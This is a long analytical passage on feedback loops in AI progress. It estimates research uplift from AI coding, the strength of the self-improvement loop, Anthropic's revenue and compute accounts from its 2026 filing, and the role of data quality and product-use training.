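Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β),

where Y is research output and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With β at one half and other work unchanged, eight times as much code raises output by the square root of 8, or 2.83-fold.

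This formula lets researchers make partial use of extra code even when their other work doesn't speed up. Kwa also tried versions in which coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If research needed them in fixed proportions, total code could never have more than doubled, so an eightfold rise rules that case out. If they were merely hard to substitute, AI would need to make coding at least 23 times as fast to explain the rise. For most of the range he considers realistic, uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9. A model in which AI speeds up trivial code more than important code gives 2.3 to 2.7.

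All of these results assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as long for the same function, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more cautious model gives an uplift of only 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write code that barely matters, or write more code because it has become fun. Quality could also be a problem. In a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

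Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5-fold and acknowledges that others at METR disagree. His argument still shows that anyone who puts the uplift well below two needs a strong explanation for all the extra code. Verbosity is a plausible one, but it would have to keep growing to explain the whole trend. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, and AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period.

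### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's role in research directly. Its R&D Automation Index put the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. Naam, writing on the economics blog Noahpinion, points out that Anthropic's chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completing none autonomously.

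Converting the share of work done by AI into a speed-up requires knowing how much human time the AI saves. If Claude leads a quarter of the projects but supervising each takes people as many hours as doing the research once did, the laboratory gets no speed-up. If those projects need almost no supervision, people can spend a third more time on the rest. Similarly, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considers an AI that does 90 per cent of the work far less useful than having everyone work ten times as fast.

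OpenAI has published success rates on tasks from its own research. Naam reports that its agents completed, without human help, 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, while Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on three-hour tasks in METR's benchmark. The tasks differ, but the gap fits Naam's argument that the task lengths measured on benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real research.

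By contrast, OpenAI's use of compute suggests that coding agents are of at least some use in its research. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. However, the company didn't publish the share itself, which could have risen from 0.1 to 10 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

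There is also some evidence about judgement. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about how to proceed in AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview won 64 per cent of these comparisons in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. The comparisons covered the choice of next step in an existing project, which is a smaller contribution than choosing the project.

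### From researchers to the laboratory

In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated that the 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

His post for Redwood Research contains a formula for the last two steps. If AI has the effect of making all research staff work X times as fast, and compute for experiments stays the same, algorithmic research goes

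X^0.55

times as fast. The exponent would be 1 if labour were the only input. Greenblatt then assumes that algorithms supply two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs the other third, which AI assistance doesn't change. Overall progress is therefore faster by a factor of

(2/3) × X^0.55 + 1/3.

The formula uses the speed-up for all research labour, so the engineering figure must first be reduced. Greenblatt later guessed a speed-up of 1.75-fold for engineering and 1.55-fold for all labour. Reducing the earlier engineering figure of 1.6 in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.45 for all labour.

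| Stage | Speed-up | Reason for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineering | 1.6× | |
| All research labour | 1.45× | AI helps less with choosing and interpreting experiments |
| Algorithmic research | 1.22× | Experiments still need the same amount of compute |
| Overall AI progress | 1.15× | A third of progress comes from larger training runs |

The largest drop comes from the exponent, which is a guess. Greenblatt also considers 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible". At a labour speed-up of 4, the figure in Anthropic's poll, overall progress would be 1.3, 1.75 or 2.1 times as fast, depending on which of the three exponents is used. The last step depends on the share of progress that comes from algorithms, which is disputed. If that share were 40 per cent instead of two thirds, the 1.15 in the table would fall to 1.09.

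Kwa applies the same exponent to his own estimates. An uplift of 2.83 makes algorithmic research 1.77 times as fast, and his preferred 2.5 makes it about 1.66 times as fast. Kwa stops there, but Greenblatt's last step would reduce the 1.66 to 1.44 for overall progress. This difference also explains why Kwa says doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold uplift and Greenblatt says 5.3-fold. Kwa means the pace of algorithmic research, while Greenblatt means the pace of all progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs.

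Dates explain some of the remaining difference between 1.15 and 1.44. Greenblatt made his estimate before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while Kwa used code from the quarter after staff began using it. Later evidence favours the higher figure, at least for Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more by September in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration (CNA, *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*).

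### From faster research to better algorithms

How much algorithms improve when research speeds up depends on r, the return to research. Eth and Davidson concluded from several areas of machine learning and computer science that r is probably above one. Their conclusion concerns a future in which AI does all of the research and the strength of the feedback loop equals r. Today a one per cent improvement in algorithms adds much less than one per cent to research effort, so the loop can still be weak even if r is above one.

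They considered two obstacles that might remain even if AI research were fully automated. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and each new model takes months to train. They think there are plausible ways around both, because better algorithms have reduced the computation that experiments and training runs need. A laboratory could use that reduction to run more experiments or finish its training runs sooner. But it can't also use the same reduction to make the next model larger, which is how laboratories have mostly used such reductions so far.

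Cunningham and colleagues put r at about one by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year, according to Ho and colleagues. Research effort has also grown about threefold a year, judging by staff numbers at leading laboratories, which have risen two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips, which has risen about 3.3-fold a year. The ratio is therefore ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

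This result is neat only by coincidence. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses in its review, r is 2.1. If it grows 1.5-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for small-scale models, r is 0.37. The dispute about the pace of algorithmic progress therefore leaves the strength of the loop uncertain by a factor of nearly six.

Using a single r also means assuming that AI speeds up every kind of algorithmic research equally. Suppose a training run uses half its compute on each of two processes, and AI helps researchers improve only one of them. Doubling the efficiency of that process makes the whole run 1.33 times as efficient. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the run would be only twice as efficient, because the other process would still use as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check,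 such as in making models run faster, and least with new network designs. If they are right, AI-assisted research could speed up progress for a while, then help less once the easily checked improvements run out.

### From better algorithms to a better model

The last link, from algorithmic efficiency to capability, has the best data. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's figures, in which ECI scores rise by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. If better algorithms are equivalent to more compute, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points.

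That assumption fails if the algorithms work well only in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue. A laboratory that improved its algorithms without scaling up would then gain fewer than 7 points. The ECI could also understate or overstate how much AI helps researchers, because it covers many kinds of ability and only some of them are useful in research. AI might improve quickly at optimising code, and so accelerate its own development, while the index rose slowly. The index could also rise quickly with little effect on AI development, if models learned mathematics and general knowledge that nobody in the laboratory needed.

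### A loop strength near 0.6

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much research effort rises with each ECI point. Multiplying that rise by r and by 6.5 gives the loop strength. If r is 1, acceleration becomes self-sustaining when each point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this threshold with two Claude models one point apart. To meet it, moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

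They estimate the actual figure from the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's Mythos poll. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. Going from no uplift to fourfold over 16 points means about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The loop strength is then

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6.

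By the amplification formula, a loop that stayed at 0.6 would eventually multiply growth by 2.5.

The starting point makes little difference. If engineers already had an uplift of 1.3 in early 2025, as METR's respondents remembered, the gain per point is 7 per cent. If AI was still slowing them down by 19 per cent, the gain is about 10 per cent. The end point is a bigger problem, because the poll was about Mythos Preview but the 16 points are measured up to Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the uplift is spread over more points and the gain per point is smaller.

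Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Their calculation also treats uplift for engineers as if it were growth in total research effort, which includes compute for experiments, though they acknowledge that the effect on research as a whole tends to be smaller. The estimate of 0.6 is therefore better read as a high estimate of the loop's average strength over this period.

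### Why Naam's loop is weaker

Naam claims that the self-improvement loop would have to become roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which would put its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2, since a self-sustaining loop has a strength of one. Cunningham and colleagues agree with him that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the two estimates have very different implications. A strength of 0.15 eventually makes growth only 1.18 times as fast as it would be without feedback. AI's usefulness would also have to improve much more to bring the loop to one from 0.15 than from 0.6.

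Changing two assumptions in the calibration can reproduce most of this gap. The table below varies the uplift while holding r at 1 and the rise in the ECI at 16 points. The last column uses Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 to convert the gain in labour into a gain in research effort.

| Uplift after 16 ECI points | Loop strength if uplift counts in full | Loop strength if labour is one of two inputs |
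|---|---|---|
| 4× (Anthropic's staff poll) | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 2.5× (Kwa) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 2× (highest median for value in METR's survey) | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 1.55× (Greenblatt) | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The discount for compute nearly halves the loop strength in every row, and replacing the staff poll with any of the other estimates reduces it further. Both changes together give 0.1 to 0.2, the same as Naam's range, even if ideas are getting harder to find no faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. The discount seems right in principle, whatever the correct exponent, because a researcher who works four times as fast with the same chips can't run four times as many experiments.

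Cunningham and colleagues describe a second method, which uses spending instead of surveys, but they could not apply it. They treat a more capable model as equivalent to a larger number of AI assistants. Older data suggest that one ECI point is equivalent to 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. The gain in research effort per point is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI assistants. No laboratory has published that share. If it were 10 per cent, each point would add 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, and the loop strength would again be 0.1 to 0.2. For the loop to sustain itself with r at 1, at least half of all research spending would have to go to running AI assistants.

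This method also exposes a problem with using surveys. As the hundredfold rise at OpenAI suggests, part of the reported uplift comes from laboratories running far more copies of their models, and better models alone would not have produced it. Crediting all of the uplift to capability therefore overstates the strength of the research loop. But laboratories presumably ran the extra copies because the models had become worth running, so an analysis that lets inference compute respond to capability should count some of that gain as feedback.

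A higher return to research (r) could reverse the comparison. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and every figure in the table doubles. Counting the fourfold uplift in full would then give a loop strength of about 1.2, enough for self-sustaining acceleration, while Greenblatt's discounted figure would still be only 0.2.

All of these figures are averages over more than a year, and the loop is probably stronger now. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Most of the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code came within two quarters, which supports this. If all of the uplift had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, the current loop strength would be twice the average. It would then be 0.2 to 0.4 on the assumptions that reproduce Naam's range and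 about 1.1 on those of Cunningham and colleagues.

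## Revenue from deployment and investment in compute

The research loop improves a laboratory's algorithms but doesn't add chips. Those come through a slower loop, in which better models attract customers, sales bring in revenue and investors, and the money pays for chips, power and larger training runs. Anthropic had to publish its accounts when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, which made part of this loop easier to measure.

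### What the accounts show

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). US rules require an auditor to check such annual figures. The 2026 figures are unaudited (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026), but they are still better evidence than a run rate, which usually multiplies a recent month's sales by twelve.

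| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure costs | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4bn | $2.0bn | $0.68 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.72 |

Most of the quarterly compute costs are derived from half-year and nine-month totals in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

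Todd put Anthropic's growth in early 2026 at 81-fold a year. According to the company's accounts, first-quarter revenue was 2.3 times the previous quarter's, equivalent to 29-fold growth a year. Both figures could be right, because a surge at the end of a quarter raises the run rate much more than the quarterly total.

Todd also asked whether Anthropic could keep growing about tenfold a year once it had caught up with OpenAI, whose revenue was growing three- to fourfold. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent in the third quarter, or 4.6-fold at an annual rate, which suggests it could not. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica*, the run rate for the end of October was about $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month, which is equivalent to 4.9-fold growth a year.

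Part of the slowdown came from price cuts and discounts, which reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to competition, saying that users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a company's sales respond within months to how its models compare with its rivals', and some of the revenue it gains is taken from them. A single company's revenue gains would therefore overstate how much model improvements raise revenue across the industry.

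### Research compute and customers' compute

Only a minority of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates the split from the filing.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn |

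The last row includes internal use, such as Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff, so it is larger than the cost of training alone. Revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold. Part of this difference comes from cheaper serving and part from scarce compute, since Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded the compute it had available.

The table also shows that Anthropic's revenue, after the cost of serving customers, became large enough to cover its research compute. In the first half of 2025, the company had about $0.14 billion left after serving its customers, enough to cover 12 per cent of its research compute. Investors had to pay for nearly all the rest. A year later it had $13.9 billion left, more than twice the cost of its research compute, though salaries, partners' fees and other expenses still produced an operating loss of $693 million for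 the half-year.

Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so Mowshowitz concludes that it has spent very little of its investors' money. That is correct about cash, but the unspent money still affects how much compute Anthropic can get, because suppliers are more willing to sign long contracts with a customer that has $131 billion in the bank.

### Whether revenue drives compute

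Anthropic buys most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months before using it, so much of the compute behind its 2026 sales must have been on order in 2025, when its annual revenue was $4.6 billion or less. The 2026 sales cannot have paid for those orders, but Anthropic may have placed them because it expected the sales and had investors who did too.

Whether compute or revenue rises first is a poor guide to which caused the other. A laboratory that correctly expects its sales to rise tenfold next year may order chips now. Its compute then rises before its revenue, just as it would if the chips had created the demand. When compute is scarce, the chips do create some of the revenue, because the laboratory can't sell answers it lacks the capacity to produce. Causation then runs in both directions, and a correlation between spending and sales, with or without a time lag, can't separate the two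 effects.

Unexpected sales are more informative, because nobody can have ordered chips for them in advance. When Anthropic's sales surged in early 2026, its compute "did not fluctuate with in-period demand", according to the filing quoted by Tom's Hardware, so revenue per dollar of compute rose sharply. In the third quarter, the company spent $5 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term contracts at prices significantly above those in its long-term deals. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic turns to such contracts when demand exceeds its planned capacity. This is good evidence that higher demand leads to more compute within a quarter or two. It doesn't show how much of that compute went into training, because Anthropic manages all its compute as one pool. The surge also made investors more optimistic, so some of the later orders may reflect better financing rather than the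 revenue itself.

Suppliers' investments in their customers also make it harder to tell how much compute is funded by revenue from deployment. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Google, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares alongside the listing. When a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its chips, the purchase counts as revenue for the supplier, but the money did not come from anyone using AI. The public offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is nearly five times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, although Anthropic does not receive the proceeds from any shares that existing shareholders sold in the offering.

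### Two ways of modelling the loop

GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, links investment in AI to economic growth in three parts. The first turns spending on chips and on hardware and software research into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do. In the third, automation raises economic output, which people can consume or invest in more compute, ordinary capital or research. Investment follows the path that maximizes the value of people's consumption over time, with a penalty for expanding too abruptly, so heavy investment can come years before the output that justifies it.

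GATE rests on the strong assumptions that enough effective compute will eventually automate every task and, in the basic version, that investors know how much compute this will take. Another assumption is that tasks AI can't yet do limit output, because automated tasks can't fully replace them. The model is useful for working out what investment would make sense under these assumptions, but less so for explaining actual spending, since real investors disagree about when AI will pay off and can change their minds together.

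The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has discussed using revenue to help predict when AI will be able to do most human work. The method extrapolates AI companies' revenue until it reaches a level that only such systems could plausibly earn. If that level were $10 trillion, a figure invented here for illustration, Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion would reach it in 2.1 years if it grew tenfold a year, and in 3.8 years at the 3.5-fold annual growth typical of OpenAI. A threshold of $50 trillion would add eight to sixteen months.

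No one knows which threshold is right, and revenue could stop growing long before it reaches any of them. The extrapolation also assumes that the loop described here keeps working and that there will be enough chips and capital to serve all those customers.

### How strong the loop might be

In the extended model of Cunningham and colleagues, compute grows one-for-one with output in the long run. Anthropic's compute costs have grown more slowly than its revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue was 13 times as high as a year earlier and compute costs were 4.3 times as high, so each one per cent of revenue growth went with about 0.57 per cent more spending on compute. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments have stayed closer to revenue growth, rising from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026, or 4.8-fold, while quarterly revenue rose 5.7-fold. On a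 logarithmic scale, that is about 0.9 per cent for each one per cent of revenue growth.

With these figures, one can roughly estimate the strength of the loop through training compute. The calculation is original and combines sources that measure different things. Todd finds that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025. If ECI scores rise by a point every three weeks or so, as they did between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, each point goes with about 9 per cent more revenue. Suppose that training compute rises in proportion, and that a unit increase in its natural logarithm adds 6.5 points. The loop strength is then

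0.09 × 1 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6.

This estimate is probably too high because it attributes every new sale to better models. Businesses were still learning to use the models they already had, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. If better models caused only half of the growth, the loop's strength falls to 0.3. Also using the 0.57 from Anthropic's bills brings the strength below 0.2. This loop also takes much longer to act than the research loop.

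| Link | Size of the response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Better models to revenue | Large for one company, smaller for the industry | Months |
| Revenue to orders for compute | Close to proportional, judging by Anthropic | Weeks to months |
| Orders to working chips | Weak at first, because supply is limited | Weeks for scarce short-term capacity, 12 months to several years for the rest |
| Training compute to capability | About 4.5 ECI points per doubling | Months of training |

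### How the loop could turn downward

Long delays make the loop vulnerable to a loss of confidence. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under deals without fixed amounts. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) emphasises that customers have made no comparable commitment and can leave at any time.

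Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, and CNN Chile's figures imply a further $378 billion by the end of 2030, or $116 billion a year on average. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. At that quarter's growth rate, revenue would pass $116 billion a year within two more quarters. If growth stopped, Anthropic would have to cover the gap between revenue and payments from its savings or from new investors, who would probably be harder to attract.

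Investors' confidence can change quickly. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, during a wider sell-off in AI shares. If money became scarce, laboratories would order fewer chips and train smaller models. Slower progress would disappoint customers and investors again. Suppliers that own shares in laboratories would lose on both their investments and their sales, leaving them less able to support the laboratories.

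The contracts would slow such a decline, at least at first. Anthropic can't cancel most of its largest deals unless the supplier fails to deliver, so chips would keep arriving. The main exception is a deal with SpaceXAI for Nvidia chips, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, and a slump would make chips cheaper for any laboratory that still had money.

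### Chips, power, capital and customers

More revenue buys more compute only if suppliers can provide it. Rental prices for AI chips had been falling by about 30 per cent a year, but Todd reports that they rose by 30 per cent over four months in early 2026. When several laboratories bid for the same chips, some of the extra revenue goes into higher prices, and a laboratory that gets more compute leaves less for the others.

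The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold. The largest training runs can outgrow the stock for a while by running longer or using a larger share of it, but in the long run training compute can grow only about as fast as chip production and design allow.

The supply of power also limits how quickly companies can turn revenue into compute. In April 2026, the head of a cloud infrastructure company said that all the power available through 2026 was already committed, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026). Faster revenue growth can't remove such a limit within the year.

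Capital has been easier to find, partly because suppliers back deals with their own credit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes deals in which institutional investors pay for chips or data centres, while Broadcom or Google agrees to absorb part of the loss if Anthropic or its data-centre partner Fluidstack stops paying. This guarantee lowers the cost of borrowing without requiring the supplier to provide the money, but it exposes the supplier to losses from a default.

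Until new capacity arrives, customers and researchers compete for the same chips. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), too much capacity erodes the laboratories' margins, while too little leaves customers with usage limits and outages that may drive them to a rival. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. If it had moved a tenth of its research compute to serving customers and earned the same return, it would have gained about $4 billion in revenue. The real gain would probably have been smaller, since additional customers may pay less than the average. Anthropic kept two thirds of its compute for research and internal use while turning demand away, giving up present revenue for better models later.

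## Data as an input and as a product of use

Customers give AI developers data as well as money. The value of that data depends on how much a model improves with better training data, and most breakdowns of AI progress don't show this.

### What token counts leave out

Training data varies in quantity, quality and kind. Quantity is usually measured in tokens. Quality is how much each token improves a model's performance on a specified test, so a collection of legal opinions may be good data for one test and poor data for another.

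The most plentiful kind of training data is web text. Developers also pay experts to write demonstrations, such as worked solutions, and use models to write synthetic text. Another kind is the graded environment, a task with an automatic check, such as a programming problem with tests. The model attempts the task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. An environment has no fixed number of tokens, because the model writes the attempts and the developer decides how many to run.

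Suppose better filtering lets a model learn as much from one trillion tokens as it used to learn from three trillion. An analyst who records only the token count will see a smaller training set, miss the improvement in its quality, and count the saving as algorithmic progress.

### Millidge's argument

In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that a large part of this supposed algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Epoch AI's review calls his the best argument for this view. Millidge points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025, has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Between the two releases, developers moved from mostly uncurated web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do. Developers also spend heavily on data, with Epoch AI putting data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic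 in the billions of dollars. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

None of this isolates the effect of data quality. Qwen3 was also trained on more text than Llama 2, which counts as additional compute. Laboratories' spending on data shows that they value it, but not how much capability it buys. If they choose data to resemble the tests, scores may also rise faster than usefulness on other tasks. Millidge proposed checking more directly by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

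### The same recipe with different data

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) kept the training recipe fixed and changed only the training set. For models with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens of text, changing the details of the filter raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, from 35 to 44 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the best filter nearly doubled the margin over chance. That filter was a simple classifier that looks at pairs of neighbouring words. Human judgements of quality helped little in finding good text.

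A model trained on the final dataset used a seventh of the compute of Llama 2 7B and scored five points higher on MMLU. This comparison isolates the effect of data less well, because Meta's training recipe also differed.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, is the closest match to Millidge's proposal. The researchers chose a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score on a set of fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, while newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

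They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. The compute savings, however, overlap. Changing both together reduced the compute needed by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas independent savings would have multiplied to 44-fold. Data's share therefore depends on which change comes first. The table assumes that each separate gain starts from the 2019 recipe and data.

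| Order of changes | Gain from data | Gain from recipe | Data's share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12× | 1.2× | 92% |
| Recipe first | 4.0× | 3.7× | 52% |
| Shapley value | 7.0× | 2.1× | 72% |

Data accounts for most of the gain in every row, though only just if the recipe changes first.

The result might not hold for large models. These training runs used less than a thousandth of the 2023 compute budget in the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues. Small models have little capacity, so poor text harms them more. Large models can learn from a wider range of text, and strict filtering might leave them so little that they have to repeat it many times. The researchers also think that new recipes mattered mainly because they made larger runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and a small experiment can't show that benefit. Li and colleagues found that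 training sets ranked in much the same order at several scales, but their largest models had only 7 billion parameters, and the savings could still differ between scales even if the ranking stayed the same.

The choice of test matters too. The Pile, a collection rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse in the experiment than an older set of web pages linked from Reddit. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so a coding test might have reversed the order.

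Using the same training recipe for every dataset can still favour some of them. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) chose its shared recipe in trials on two datasets, then applied it to the others without retuning. The paper warns that a different recipe could change which dataset performs best.

There is also some evidence for larger algorithmic gains. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, credits Muon, a newer method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, with about a twofold compute saving by itself. It also describes a saving of more than tenfold without distillation or synthetic data, although better-filtered web text could have contributed.

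The controlled experiments support Millidge's claim for the pretraining of small models, but they provide much weaker evidence about frontier models or post-training. It would also be wrong to credit data with whatever gains algorithms can't explain. Gundlach and colleagues left part of the historical efficiency gain unexplained, and Fogelson, a coauthor, has stressed that they don't claim data must account for the rest.

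### Who gets credit for synthetic data

Synthetic text can save a lot of training compute. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* cites the BeyondWeb project, in which systematically rephrasing web documents made training 7.7 times faster. A laboratory makes such text by running an earlier model, which uses inference compute, and following a method that someone invented. The result could be credited in part to each of compute, data, algorithms and feedback.

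Suppose the invented laboratory trains two models with 10²⁵ operations each. The first learns from web text. The laboratory then uses the first model to rewrite that text, which takes 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and trains the second on the result. The second model is as capable as one trained on the original text with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, a gain equivalent to three doublings of training compute.

| Accounting rule | What gets the three doublings |
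|---|---|
| Count compute in the final run and call the rest algorithms | Algorithms |
| Compare the two training sets under the same recipe | Data |
| Count all compute, including the rewriting | Compute |
| Ask what would have happened without the earlier model | Feedback |

Each rule correctly answers a different question. The compute rule matters most to a government that wants to limit training. A cap of 2 × 10²⁵ operations per run wouldn't stop this laboratory, although it used four times that amount in total.

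The answer changes again if the laboratory trains ten models on the same text and divides the rewriting compute equally among them. Each model then accounts for 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Compute explains only 0.8 of the three doublings, and the other 2.2 belong to the remainder, whatever the analyst calls it.

Published estimates usually leave out the compute used to make the data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that distillation and synthetic data may heavily influence its estimated relationship between compute and capability. If developers shift compute from training to making data, the residual will grow even if their methods stay the same.

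Graded environments cause the same accounting problem, because people design the tasks while the model uses compute to generate the attempts. But unlike distillation, they can help extend the frontier, because an automatic check can confirm a correct solution even if no earlier model could reliably find one.

### Training on product use

Simulated environments reproduce a computer well but are less good at reproducing the person using it. This is the main reason Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding agent Composer on real use, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it again in about five hours.

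In a live comparison of Composer versions, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. The model also responded 10.3 per cent faster. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

Cursor had already used this approach for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

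0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. For the same number of requests, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 per cent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so users benefited mainly from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions.

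In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji, then trained the chatbot using those predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on the heart reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent, and a larger weight raised it by 28 per cent. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so even the larger gain is roughly 0.3 more hearts per thousand messages.

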